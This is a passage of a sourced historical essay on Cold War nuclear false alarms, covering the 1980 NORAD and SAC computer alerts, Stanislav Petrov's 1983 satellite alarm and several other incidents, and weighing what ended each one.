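SAC's controller had the engines started because his standing instruction required it, not because he believed in the attack. Brown wrote in his memo of 7 June that SAC took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous. In his second memo, on 13 June, he explained that the practice arose because SAC no longer kept some of its nuclear-armed bombers in the air, as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Keeping them on the ground was safer, and it was possible because the United States expected more advance notice of a crisis. In return, the crews had to react to every missile warning, however unlikely it might look afterwards.

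This is a reasonable defence of a modest precaution, and starting the engines was far less dangerous than flying armed bombers around the clock. But it does not explain why the controller could not look at the sensor data first. Even for submarine missiles, which left the bombers the least time to escape, those data were on the same board as the false count, and the controller could have checked them in seconds.

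The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already begun to change the rule. On 12 June and again on 27 June, they directed commands not to raise their alert or move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. On 13 June the Joint Staff's director of operations held a conference call with SAC, NORAD and the other major commands to make sure they understood the procedures, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980). So on the day Brown told the president that bombers had to go on alert at any warning, his generals were telling the commands that a computer warning had to be confirmed first. Brown may have been explaining what SAC had done on 3 and 6 June rather than what it would do next time.

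Budura describes a slightly looser rule for SAC, which would hold back until either NORAD reported medium or high confidence or direct sensor data arrived. According to the senators, the duty officer was to compare NORAD's figures with the direct data "under most conditions". Some exception was probably unavoidable, because a real attack might begin by destroying the sensors SAC needed for confirmation.

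Under either version, the crews would have stayed in their quarters on both days in June, because no sensor had detected anything and NORAD had no confidence in the figures. The rule could not protect against sensor errors, such as the radar track of a falling rocket body that had alarmed Odom in October 1979.

NORAD also changed the line-check message so that it reported only the state of the communications system and contained no missile counts. It added an alarm that sounded in its command post if a message with missile counts did go out, and a display that showed the staff what the other posts were receiving. Together, these sensible repairs meant that a broken chip could no longer look like an attack in the same way.

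### How well the human part worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. They wrote that the equipment had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction." This is well supported as far as nuclear launch is concerned. No bomber left the ground, nobody convened a Missile Attack Conference, and the officers had good reasons for rejecting what they saw.

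The GAO took a more serious view, writing that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither gave details. The known Soviet response was milder than Brezhnev's protest in November. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko raised the alerts with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin asked about them at a meeting with Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance as secretary of state. American forces may have done more in response to the alerts than officials admitted. As the National Security Archive points out, The New York Times reported on 18 June that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had been informed, but the Pentagon's fact sheet included neither detail.

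The senators' verdict is too generous about everything short of a launch. People correctly evaluated the warning within about three minutes, but their evaluation had surprisingly little effect on what the organization did for the next half hour. Two conferences followed, one aircraft took off and another taxied for take-off. On 6 June bomber crews started their engines in response to a fault that had already caused a false warning on the same display that week. The officers' judgement limited how far the response could go, but the procedures largely determined the steps taken within that limit.

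Hart and Goldwater noticed part of this problem. They found "an air of confusion" after the posts had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether checklists could cover every scenario. They thought an officer under the pressure of a real attack would badly need steps worked out in advance. But they asked whether controllers' training struck the right balance between relying on the checklist and using sound judgement, and left that question open.

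The June alerts suggest that the checklist counted for much more than officers' own judgment. An officer had clear instructions for a possible attack but apparently none for a screen he had good reason to think was broken. The Joint Chiefs' new rule addressed this by adding the officers' most useful check to the procedure. That was probably wiser than asking each controller to decide for himself when to disobey his instructions, though it covered only the kind of error that had just occurred.

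### The fear of ignoring a real attack

Brown told Carter that the alerts had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one. The senators asked whether controllers, who had dealt well with false data, could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of it. An enemy who managed to feed false data into the system might keep the command posts busy looking for a fault while his missiles were on their way.

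Nothing in the three alerts shows that officers had become careless. They dismissed the figures of 28 May, which vanished in six seconds, but SAC reacted without hesitation to the much longer displays of 3 and 6 June. But the danger Brown described would have grown with each further alarm, and the remedies could not remove it entirely. The telephone link let officers reject a false display more quickly, and the confirmation rule kept crews from scrambling over a false alarm. Both also made it a little easier to lose time over a true warning, especially if the sensors were damaged.

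Brown chose to repair the computers and rely on what he called "human safeguards". He set up a task force of outside computer experts and warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. Odom thought an inquiry under Brown's control would not convince the critics, and that the Joint Chiefs and SAC should not be left to review the failures alone. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to set up a commission, perhaps under former defense secretary James Schlesinger.

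Odom also wanted to make the speed of warnings matter less. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which could not be reversed once begun and had consequences that the planners barely understood. He argued that the United States should be able to absorb even a very large attack and respond under the president's control at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". That would have made it less dangerous to doubt a warning, whatever had caused the warning. Work on the computers went more slowly than Brown had hoped. In 1985 Bowsher told Congress that NORAD had addressed the faults behind the alerts of 1979 and 1980, but that false events had not stopped and replacement computers would not be ready before 1992.

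## The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from computers that processed or transmitted sensor data, so American officers could reject them by checking the sensors. The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 started with a sensor. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, a satellite monitoring the American missile fields detected a bright signal, and computers on the ground classified it as a missile launch and then as a salvo of five. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had much less to check the warning against than the Americans did, but he told his superiors that it was false.

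The evidence is also thinner than for the American alarms, which were documented in memos within hours or days. For Soviet accidents, such documents are "virtually nonexistent", writes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and the main sceptic about the claim that Petrov prevented a war, in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The remaining sources are memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, above all Petrov's own.

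### How Oko watched for missiles

The satellite belonged to a system called Oko, or "eye". *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that Oko's satellites, unlike American ones, could not pick out the heat of a rocket against the ground below. They looked sideways across the edge of the planet instead, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. Each followed an elongated orbit that took it nearly 40,000 km from the Earth, and could see the missile fields for about six hours a day.

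Four satellites were enough to cover the fields around the clock, but the designers planned for nine because sunlight, direct or reflected from clouds, could blind a satellite, and they wanted others watching from different positions at the same time. Podvig counts only seven in September 1983. His launch records show why: a satellite launched in April had broken down by mid-August, and another, launched in July, never reached its working orbit. With seven, only one satellite could see the fields at some times of day.

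The satellites sent their images directly to Serpukhov-15, a closed military site about 70 km southwest of Moscow. Computers there analysed the infrared signal to detect launches. As an extra check, the operators used a picture from smaller telescopes on the same satellite.

### Sunlight over Montana

The usual explanation of the alarm is that clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how this could have happened. It was still afternoon in Montana, though northern Europe was dark. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was close to the top of its orbit. When the alarm went off, Malmstrom Air Force Base, a large Minuteman field in Montana, was on a straight line between the satellite and the sun.

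Oko's sideways view should have protected it from sunlight, because light loses much of its infrared when it travels through so much air. Clouds also normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little reaches any one point. But high clouds could have defeated both protections. They would have been above much of the absorbing air, and near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have reported one launch after another.

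The alignment follows from geometry. Testimony gives some support for the role of sunlight and software. A high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and Petrov and other sources gave a similar explanation in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). The clouds over Malmstrom, which Forden and his co-authors call a "guess", are an inference, as are the mirror-like reflection and the explanation of why the system reported five launches.

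They also point out that the next year the Soviet Union stationed a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic, where it saw the missile fields from another angle. This is weaker support than it seems because, according to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union had registered the position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982. The alarm may still have hurried the launch.

### Petrov's night

Petrov was 44 and in the commander's chair when the siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word for "launch". A profile in the Sun Journal describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards him. He shouted into the intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

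Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. He held a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, while another officer shouted down the line at him to stay calm and do his job. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he decided it was false.

His interviews agree on this outline but differ on details. He told the Sun Journal that he was not sweating, while in the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* he was "drenched in sweat". Such differences are normal in memories told over many years and matter little. It matters much more that the popular accounts are misleading about what he reported to his superiors.

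Petrov reported a false alarm rather than an attack, but some accounts suggest that he reported nothing. According to the introduction to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he decided not to report the launches to his superiors. Later in the article, he telephones the duty officer at army headquarters and reports a system malfunction. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, includes only the first part, so that Petrov tells nobody. Even Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". But Petrov told The Washington Post that he had advised the others that the alarm was false, and Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), based on a 2015 interview, gives the same account.

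Petrov could not have kept the warning to himself either. A report of a single launch did not usually go straight to the General Staff, the top military command. This time the reports came so fast that the system alerted the General Staff automatically, before he had judged whether they were real. Podvig also thinks that the alarm went to the top of the chain of command and that Petrov's assessment followed it.

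An unsigned list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, contradicts this. According to the list, the data reached the warning system's command post, but no false warning went out to the posts the system was supposed to notify. Both versions could be true if the satellite signal reached the General Staff as an unconfirmed alarm and nobody issued a formal warning of attack. No document settles the point, and the evidence for automatic transmission is mostly Petrov's memory and what historians know of the procedure.

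The BBC also calls his decision a breach of instructions. As he remembered the rule, the decision had to follow the computer readouts, and he did depart from it. But his job was to check the satellites' warnings, which included judging whether one was false.

### His reasons

Petrov's best-known reason was the small number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive American attack, meant to overwhelm Soviet defences in one stroke. He reasoned that nobody would begin a war "with only five missiles". This reasoning was good as long as a real attack was very likely to be large. Soviet planners did fear a strike on the leadership, which might have needed few missiles, but five fired from Montana would have taken about half an hour to arrive, giving everyone else time to react. Oko was also poorly suited to counting a few launches. Podvig describes it as a system for detecting a mass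 attack that could not be relied on to detect individual missiles.

Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. The military had formally accepted it in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. He told The Washington Post that the authorities had rushed it into service and that it was "raw". The early satellites were indeed unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these destroyed 11 of the first 31.

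In 2015 he seemed to tell Time the opposite, that "we built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms". The two statements are compatible if this one described what the designers intended and the other described how well they had succeeded. He told the BBC that the strength of the alarm itself made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could have passed them all under the circumstances. Passing more checks should normally make a warning more credible, but these checks presumably all worked on the same satellite's signal, so one very bright reflection could have satisfied them all.

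The lack of confirmation from elsewhere is harder to assess because the interviews describe different sources. In the Washington Post interview, the ground radars showed no sign of an attack. But Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so the radars would have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. The lack of radar detections was therefore almost no evidence of a false alarm when Petrov made his decision.

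The BBC instead mentions "satellite radar operators" who had registered no missiles. They were probably the people watching the picture from the satellite's smaller telescopes, since Oko carried no radar. Podvig writes that this visual check did not confirm the launches. It was the best evidence Petrov had at the time, but it was much weaker than the American officers' evidence in 1979 and 1980 because it came from the same satellite whose signal he doubted. His rules also treated the people watching the picture as a support service.

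Podvig adds that Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and NATO was planning a large nuclear exercise for the autumn. Such tension could make an attack seem more likely, but Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to begin in a far more serious crisis.

These reasons did not make him certain. He told the BBC and Time that he had put the odds at 50-50, and he gave the same figure in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015). In the 1999 interview he called his decision partly a guess and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". The figure may be a later way of saying that he was unsure. If he meant it literally, the reasons above only brought him to even odds, and he decided as he did because, as he told Time, he did not want to be responsible for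 starting a third world war.

On that reading, Petrov reported more confidence than he had. He chose the mistake he thought less terrible, which is a defensible way to decide when the evidence is balanced. But the same reasoning would have led him to report a real attack of five missiles as a false alarm. His superiors also could not tell from the words "false alarm" that he was only half sure.

### Whether another officer would have done the same

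Petrov thought another officer would have raised the alarm. He told the BBC that his colleagues were lucky he was on shift that night. He said he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who "were taught to give and obey orders".

Petrov knew the system unusually well. He had worked on it since it began in the 1970s and, according to Time, had helped design and install the command centre. An officer who had only learned to operate it might have given more weight to a warning with the highest reliability grade.

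But Petrov's remark is a guess, made thirty years later, about how his colleagues would have behaved, and no interviews with them are available to test it. He also seems to have assumed that the alarm depended on someone making a telephone call. It had probably reached the General Staff already, so another officer could have changed only the assessment that followed. That officer might have confirmed the attack, said that he could not tell, or waited a few minutes for more launches, which never came.

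Some of Petrov's reasons did not depend on his background. Every officer with the same training had learned that an attack would be massive, and the visual operators would have given any officer the same answer. Podvig finds that operators widely considered the warning systems unreliable and tended to interpret ambiguous signals accordingly.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the Soviet land-based missiles. Only one centre obeyed. The others recognized the order as an error and did not follow the standard procedure. This is only rough evidence of how professional soldiers reacted to a machine's mistake. The order was to raise readiness, not a report of incoming missiles, and the centres may have consulted each other, so their responses can't be counted as 30 separate judgements.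 Still, the incident is evidence against the idea that only an engineer would have questioned the computer. Petrov was probably better placed than most to doubt the 1983 warning, but he was not the only Soviet officer likely to do so.

### The investigation

Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but investigators then asked why he had not written everything down during the alarm. He answered that he had been holding a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other. He believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the system had gone into service with serious flaws.

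In 1999 Petrov said that he had been neither punished nor rewarded. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, not for his correct judgement that the alarm was false. He may not have counted the reprimand as a punishment.

The military took the fault itself seriously. The commission reported to the minister of defense, who had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, according to a 2022 post by Podvig for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project. Programmers rewrote the software meant to filter out reflected sunlight. Petrov told Time that finding the cause had taken six months.

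Petrov kept quiet for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the Soviet army. The story came out after the Soviet Union collapsed, and he received several international awards while living on a small pension near Moscow. When Time's reporter mentioned his heroism, he replied, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job." He died on 19 May 2017, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

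### What would have happened otherwise

Most popular accounts assume that Soviet leaders would have fired their missiles before the American ones landed. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, agreed that leaders told of an attack would have retaliated, and Futility Closet (2009) quotes him calling the alarm "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The two disagree mainly about how the Soviet system was designed to respond to a warning.

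Podvig notes that Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Each level could assess the alarm, but only the top one could act on it. In 2022 he thought it "certain" that one of these levels would have recognized the alarm as false, but by 2025 he had softened this to "likely".

The softer claim, that the higher levels could catch a mistake, is easier to support. In January 1978, training data from a radar site in the Far East showed a Chinese missile attack and set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre called it off only about seven minutes before the projected impact. In 1983 the higher levels could have checked the radars after about 15 minutes, when real missiles would have begun to appear. Petrov, however, told the BBC that nobody could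 have corrected a mistake of his. He knew how much weight his report carried, but he was not in a position to know what the General Staff would have done with it.

Podvig's second premise concerns Soviet strategy. In the late 1960s a high-level commission studied how the country should use its missiles. Soviet planners rejected launch on warning in favour of a "deep second strike", which meant absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. They expected many of their missiles to survive, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the silos. They also had no radars far outside their borders to give them more time. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to move towards "launch under attack". The American Joint Chiefs used this phrase to mean launching before the first impact, but the Soviet Union meant launching its remaining missiles after the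 first warheads had exploded on its territory, while the attack continued. This required silos strong enough to launch missiles after neighbouring silos had been hit.

Under this procedure, a warning could at most have led to a "preliminary command", which connected the links that carried launch orders to the missiles. In peacetime these links were physically disconnected, so no order could get through. The national leadership, probably the general secretary, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff, had to approve the preliminary command. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide against it.

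Blair (2014) gave a very different account of Soviet strategy in *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. He wrote that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. He argued that neither country could risk waiting out an attack, since a few warheads could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Fear of being unable to retaliate then pushed both sides towards firing early, or even first.

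This was a real problem, but Blair's best evidence for it comes from the American side: declassified studies of how easily Soviet missiles could destroy the US leadership, and testimony from a former commander of American strategic forces. His Soviet evidence is deep bunkers and Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if the leadership had been destroyed. These fit Podvig's account at least as well, because a government that has invested in ways to retaliate after its leaders are dead has less need to launch before the first explosion.

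Podvig was once less definite about Soviet strategy. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book he edited in 2001, lists launch on warning as one of the main Soviet options. The chapter relied heavily on Blair's research. His later view draws on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a specialist on Soviet command and control, and on an interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of Soviet strategic forces. These are better sources on Soviet practice than an analogy with the United States, but they are recollections, not the orders in force in 1983.

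The 2001 chapter nevertheless gives strong reason to think that the alarm would not have started an accidental war that night. Leaders could order a launch only after the warning system had transmitted a formal "missile attack" signal, and radar had to confirm a satellite detection before the system could send one. Leaders could also have the signal generated by hand, but that arrangement was for a deliberate first strike and required the minister of defense as well as the supreme commander. Blair himself described the Soviet system as relying on both satellites and radars. So even if he was right that Soviet leaders planned to launch on warning, the satellite alarm should not have been enough without radar confirmation, which would not have come because there were no missiles to detect.

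This assumes that the rules worked in September 1983 as the later descriptions suggest. The portable terminal, or "nuclear suitcase", that would let the Soviet leader take part in such a decision remotely was still under development. Forden and colleagues thought it unclear what arrangements for launch authority existed at the time. The leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, and The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* quotes an American intelligence review that described Soviet release authority as "held captive" to the succession of leaders. His illness might have slowed any approval, but it might also have left more of the decision to his generals.

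Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials also feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. In a 1981 speech in the same collection, Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. This fear makes it more plausible that the leadership would have believed a false alarm, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have fired before the radars confirmed it.

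On balance, a Soviet launch was very unlikely even if Petrov had confirmed the attack. A preliminary command was a more realistic danger, since Podvig thinks the threshold for giving one was "not prohibitively high". The command would have removed an important peacetime barrier in response to a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, and American forces might have gone on alert if they had detected the change. Podvig wrote in 2022 that "we simply don't know what would have happened" if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm.

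## Other nuclear false alarms and what ended each one

Around 1980, American officers had to assess a possible missile threat every few days, and the public heard about almost none of these cases. Hart and Goldwater obtained counts of the conference calls from January 1979 to June 1980, a period that includes the November 1979 and June 1980 alerts.

| Type of call | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
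|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these calls were not about false alarms. Officers held the routine ones for events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Sometimes a sensor had detected something physical, such as heat resembling a rocket motor's. At other times, staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce unusual readings. The senators explained that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up many things that were not missiles.

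The other 147 calls were about detections of possible threats to North America. These come closer to false alarms, but some probably concerned real missiles heading somewhere harmless, such as Soviet test missiles. The senators do not make clear whether the 147 include any calls caused by computer faults, which were a separate problem.

Only four of the calls in these eighteen months were at the second level, and none reached the third. *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, a popular 2018 list of false alarms from Gulf News, gives a plausible number but a misleading description when it says the Cold War government routinely handled "hundreds of anomalies that could have led to a nuclear launch".

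The calls also became much more frequent. Officers held about four routine calls a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, while calls about possible threats went from one every five days to one every two or three. The senators do not explain the increase. NORAD may have been reconfiguring its sensors more often, or officers may have called conferences more readily after the scare of November 1979, in which case the counts partly measure the officers' caution.

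The GAO's 1981 audit lists a fifth Threat Assessment Conference, on 6 June 1980, which is almost certainly a mistake, given the White House memo from that afternoon. The audit's first four entries follow the senators' list almost word for word, so the GAO probably added the fifth itself. It was also careless with the list on the next page, where it blames the alert of 15 March 1980 on the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, which had caused the one on 3 October 1979.

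The eighteen months that the senators covered, which had four Threat Assessment Conferences, may not have been typical either. Odom noted that the conference on 21 June 1978, caused by a computer mistake at the PARCS radar, was already the third that year.

### The moon, a test tape and the sun

The first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose into its radar beams and set off alarm level five at NORAD, the highest at the time. According to Ray's official Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. The radars scanned a lower and an upper layer of sky, and the moon took 20 minutes to get from one to the other, by which time some real missiles would have landed.

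The Air Force had originally required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but nobody seems to have thought of the moon. Thule also had no tracking radar yet, the equipment meant to reduce false alarms, because the Air Force had left it out of the first phase to save money. Over the following months, passing vehicles and maintenance equipment caused more false alarms, though only in one layer at a time. Satellites and their debris then caused alarms in both layers, so detecting an object in both was no longer good evidence of a missile. Engineers had fixed that problem by July 1961.

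Other accounts of the moonrise are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the radar's certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent and notes that some sources describe panic while others describe a calm check. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, bombers stood ready on the runways, and the engineer Brainerd Holmes worked out the cause after hearing the signals described over the telephone at home. In Time's *Actuals*, a review of a television dramatization, NORAD's commander rejects the warning because the computers showed no point of origin and no points of impact.

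McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, agrees in the memoir *BMEWS* that the speeds and angles did not fit a real missile. McManus also writes that the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters stayed locked for several hours, but this cannot be right because the complex did not open until 1966.

Ray's account of why NORAD dismissed the alarm is the most reliable because it draws on the contractor's final report and the command's own histories, although an official historian may have played down the fright. Holmes's telephone call could also have happened. NORAD's staff could see that the data did not fit a missile attack without knowing that they were looking at the moon.

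Two years later, on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that they had detected a missile attack from Cuba on Florida. They had put in a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon and appeared on the radar. *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against keeping missiles on high alert, reports that rechecking the data seemed to confirm the attack. The alarm ended when the expected explosion did not happen.

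The Moorestown alarm, like the alert of November 1979, began with a simulation on equipment that was also watching for real missiles. In 1979 the sensors contradicted the test data within a minute, but the Moorestown radar was also picking up a real object, which supported the test data. Nobody seems to have found the error in time to stop a response, if anyone had been about to order one.

On 23 May 1967 the sun produced the largest radio burst recorded in the twentieth century. The noise covered the frequency of the BMEWS radars, which by then also operated in Alaska and England. It interfered with the radars rather than creating tracks that looked like missiles, so this was not quite a false alarm in the usual sense. The danger was that commanders would mistake the interference for deliberate jamming before an attack.

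The Air Force happened to have people who could recognize the solar storm. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues explain in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* that its weather service had opened a solar forecasting centre in 1965, with one forecaster and one observer, and had since moved it into Cheyenne Mountain. The forecasters told NORAD about the storm in real time. Other agencies did not know about it and "made uninformed decisions", according to a later account quoted in the paper. There are no detailed records of what each bomber base did, but some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, Knipp told EARTH Magazine for its article *Space weather forecasters avert war*.

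University of Colorado Boulder's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) reports on a paper whose authors believe the correct diagnosis prevented a disaster. The forecasters probably did prevent much confusion. Whether they prevented a disaster is harder to assess, partly because three of the authors had retired from the weather service and the account they quote traces to that service's own documents from the early 1980s. It is also unclear whether anyone considered doing more than putting bombers on alert.

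### Falling debris and real launches

In the autumn of 1979, objects falling out of orbit set off two alarms within a few weeks. One was the Mount Hebo alarm of 3 October. In his memo about it, Odom mentioned the other, a track that the PARCS radar had recently reported with "high confidence". The track was accurate, but it was of a decaying space object. The senators list no Threat Assessment Conference for the PARCS report, so officers presumably handled it at a lower level.

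NORAD's high confidence in the system was little help because both radars had detected something real, and a radar that is working perfectly can still track a piece of an old rocket.

The Kuril alert of March 1980 involved real missiles. Early in flight, one missile's range of possible impact points, known as a threat fan, reached North America. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. on 14 March. (The senators date the alert to 15 March, probably because they used Greenwich time.) Two minutes later the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers had determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

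Odom thought calling the conference was prudent, though the duty officers might have managed without it. He wrote of two missiles, while the senators counted four, perhaps because the call concerned only two. The protective steps began before anyone had established where the missiles would land, much as they had in June, when there were no missiles.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radars could not distinguish it from a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues worked out why from the flight data.

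The first two stages dropped away too low for the radars to detect. The third burned out below the radar horizon but coasted up into view behind the rest of the rocket, where it looked like a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed at about the same height and speed as a Trident powered by its second stage, and the nosecone came off at a similar point.

Even a single rocket flying away from Russia was worrying because it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Nuclear explosions high on that path could have blinded Russia's radars just before a larger attack.

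The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* calls it the only known time a leader's nuclear briefcase has been activated in response to a possible attack. Yeltsin conferred with his advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

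People still disagree about how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but finds that officials in Moscow quickly realized the mistake. Podvig's PONARS Eurasia memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, reports the Russian military's position that the system worked exactly as intended and stopped the alarm at the right time. The Russian government has never officially disclosed the details.

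The Russians had good reason to doubt that they were under attack. Their satellites monitored the American missile fields and, Forden and colleagues infer, showed no launches. An attack meant to blind the radars made little sense if nothing followed it. But the satellites did not cover the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which Tridents might come, which may be why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

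A Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it. The military was right that its system had avoided a mistake, but doing so had taken about as long as a real attack would have needed to succeed. The satellites had provided reassurance, but by 2000 so many had failed that they could work for at most 17 hours a day, according to an American estimate that Forden and colleagues cite.

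### What ended the alarms

| Alarm | Cause | Highest known response | What ended it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | NORAD's highest alarm level | No predicted impacts | Ray |
| Moorestown, October 1962 | Test tape and a passing satellite | Attack report to NORAD | Expected explosion did not happen | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Solar storm, May 1967 | Radio noise from the sun | Some bomber crews apparently sent to the runway | Forecasters recognized the storm | Knipp and colleagues; EARTH Magazine |
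| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Falling rocket body | Threat Assessment Conference | No second radar confirmed it, and the time of impact was passing | Odom |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Real training launches | Threat Assessment Conference, and command aircraft began to roll | Impact points fixed in Kamchatka | Odom |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Research rocket that resembled a Trident | Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase activated | Tracking, probably helped by satellites | Forden and colleagues; Smithsonian Magazine |

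Tracking resolved more of these alarms than any other method. The Kuril and Norwegian alarms ended once officers could see where the missiles or the rocket was going. The moonrise alarm was similar, because the computers never found a point of impact for the objects on the radar.

A second kind of sensor was decisive in November 1979 and June 1980, when satellites and radars showed no sign of the attack that the computers displayed, and it probably helped in 1995. At Mount Hebo, the duty officer had a reason to wait because no other radar had confirmed the detection. A second radar is a weaker check than a satellite, because both radars can track the same piece of debris.

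The 1967 scare ended because forecasters knew about the solar storm. Outside knowledge also helped in March 1980, when people who knew about the tests recognized stray test data. This kind of check works only if someone with the relevant knowledge can reach the people judging the warning. In 1967 the forecasters were in the same building as NORAD's decision makers, but the other agencies still acted without knowing about the storm.

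The Moorestown alarm ended when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion, and the same thing helped to end the one at Mount Hebo. This is the least reassuring of these endings, because a country that waits to learn whether the warning was true gives up the option of launching before the first impact. Waiting at Mount Hebo risked unusually little, since the predicted impact was in the sea.

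One person's doubt was decisive in at most one of the nine episodes (these six plus those of 1979, 1980 and 1983). That one was Petrov's, and even his superiors might have caught the error without him. The Mount Hebo call comes closest among the others, because the duty officer held back while the evidence was still incomplete. People made the judgement every time, but they usually had evidence that would probably have led another competent officer to the same conclusion.

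The nine episodes went unusually far or were later written about, so they are not a representative sample of all alarms. The senators do not describe what settled each of the 147 calls about possible threats.

Popular lists also include events that did not begin with a missile sensor and so offer little evidence of how officers judge sensor warnings. Gulf News mentions a Soviet alert in the Far East in August 1984, two days after President Reagan joked into a live microphone that bombing would begin in five minutes. A low-level officer reportedly ordered the alert, and a higher authority cancelled it after about half an hour. American intelligence officials called it "a non-event". The same article describes the mistaken public warning of a missile attack on Hawaii in January 2018, which frightened many people but did not reach the military's chain of command.

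### The missing cases

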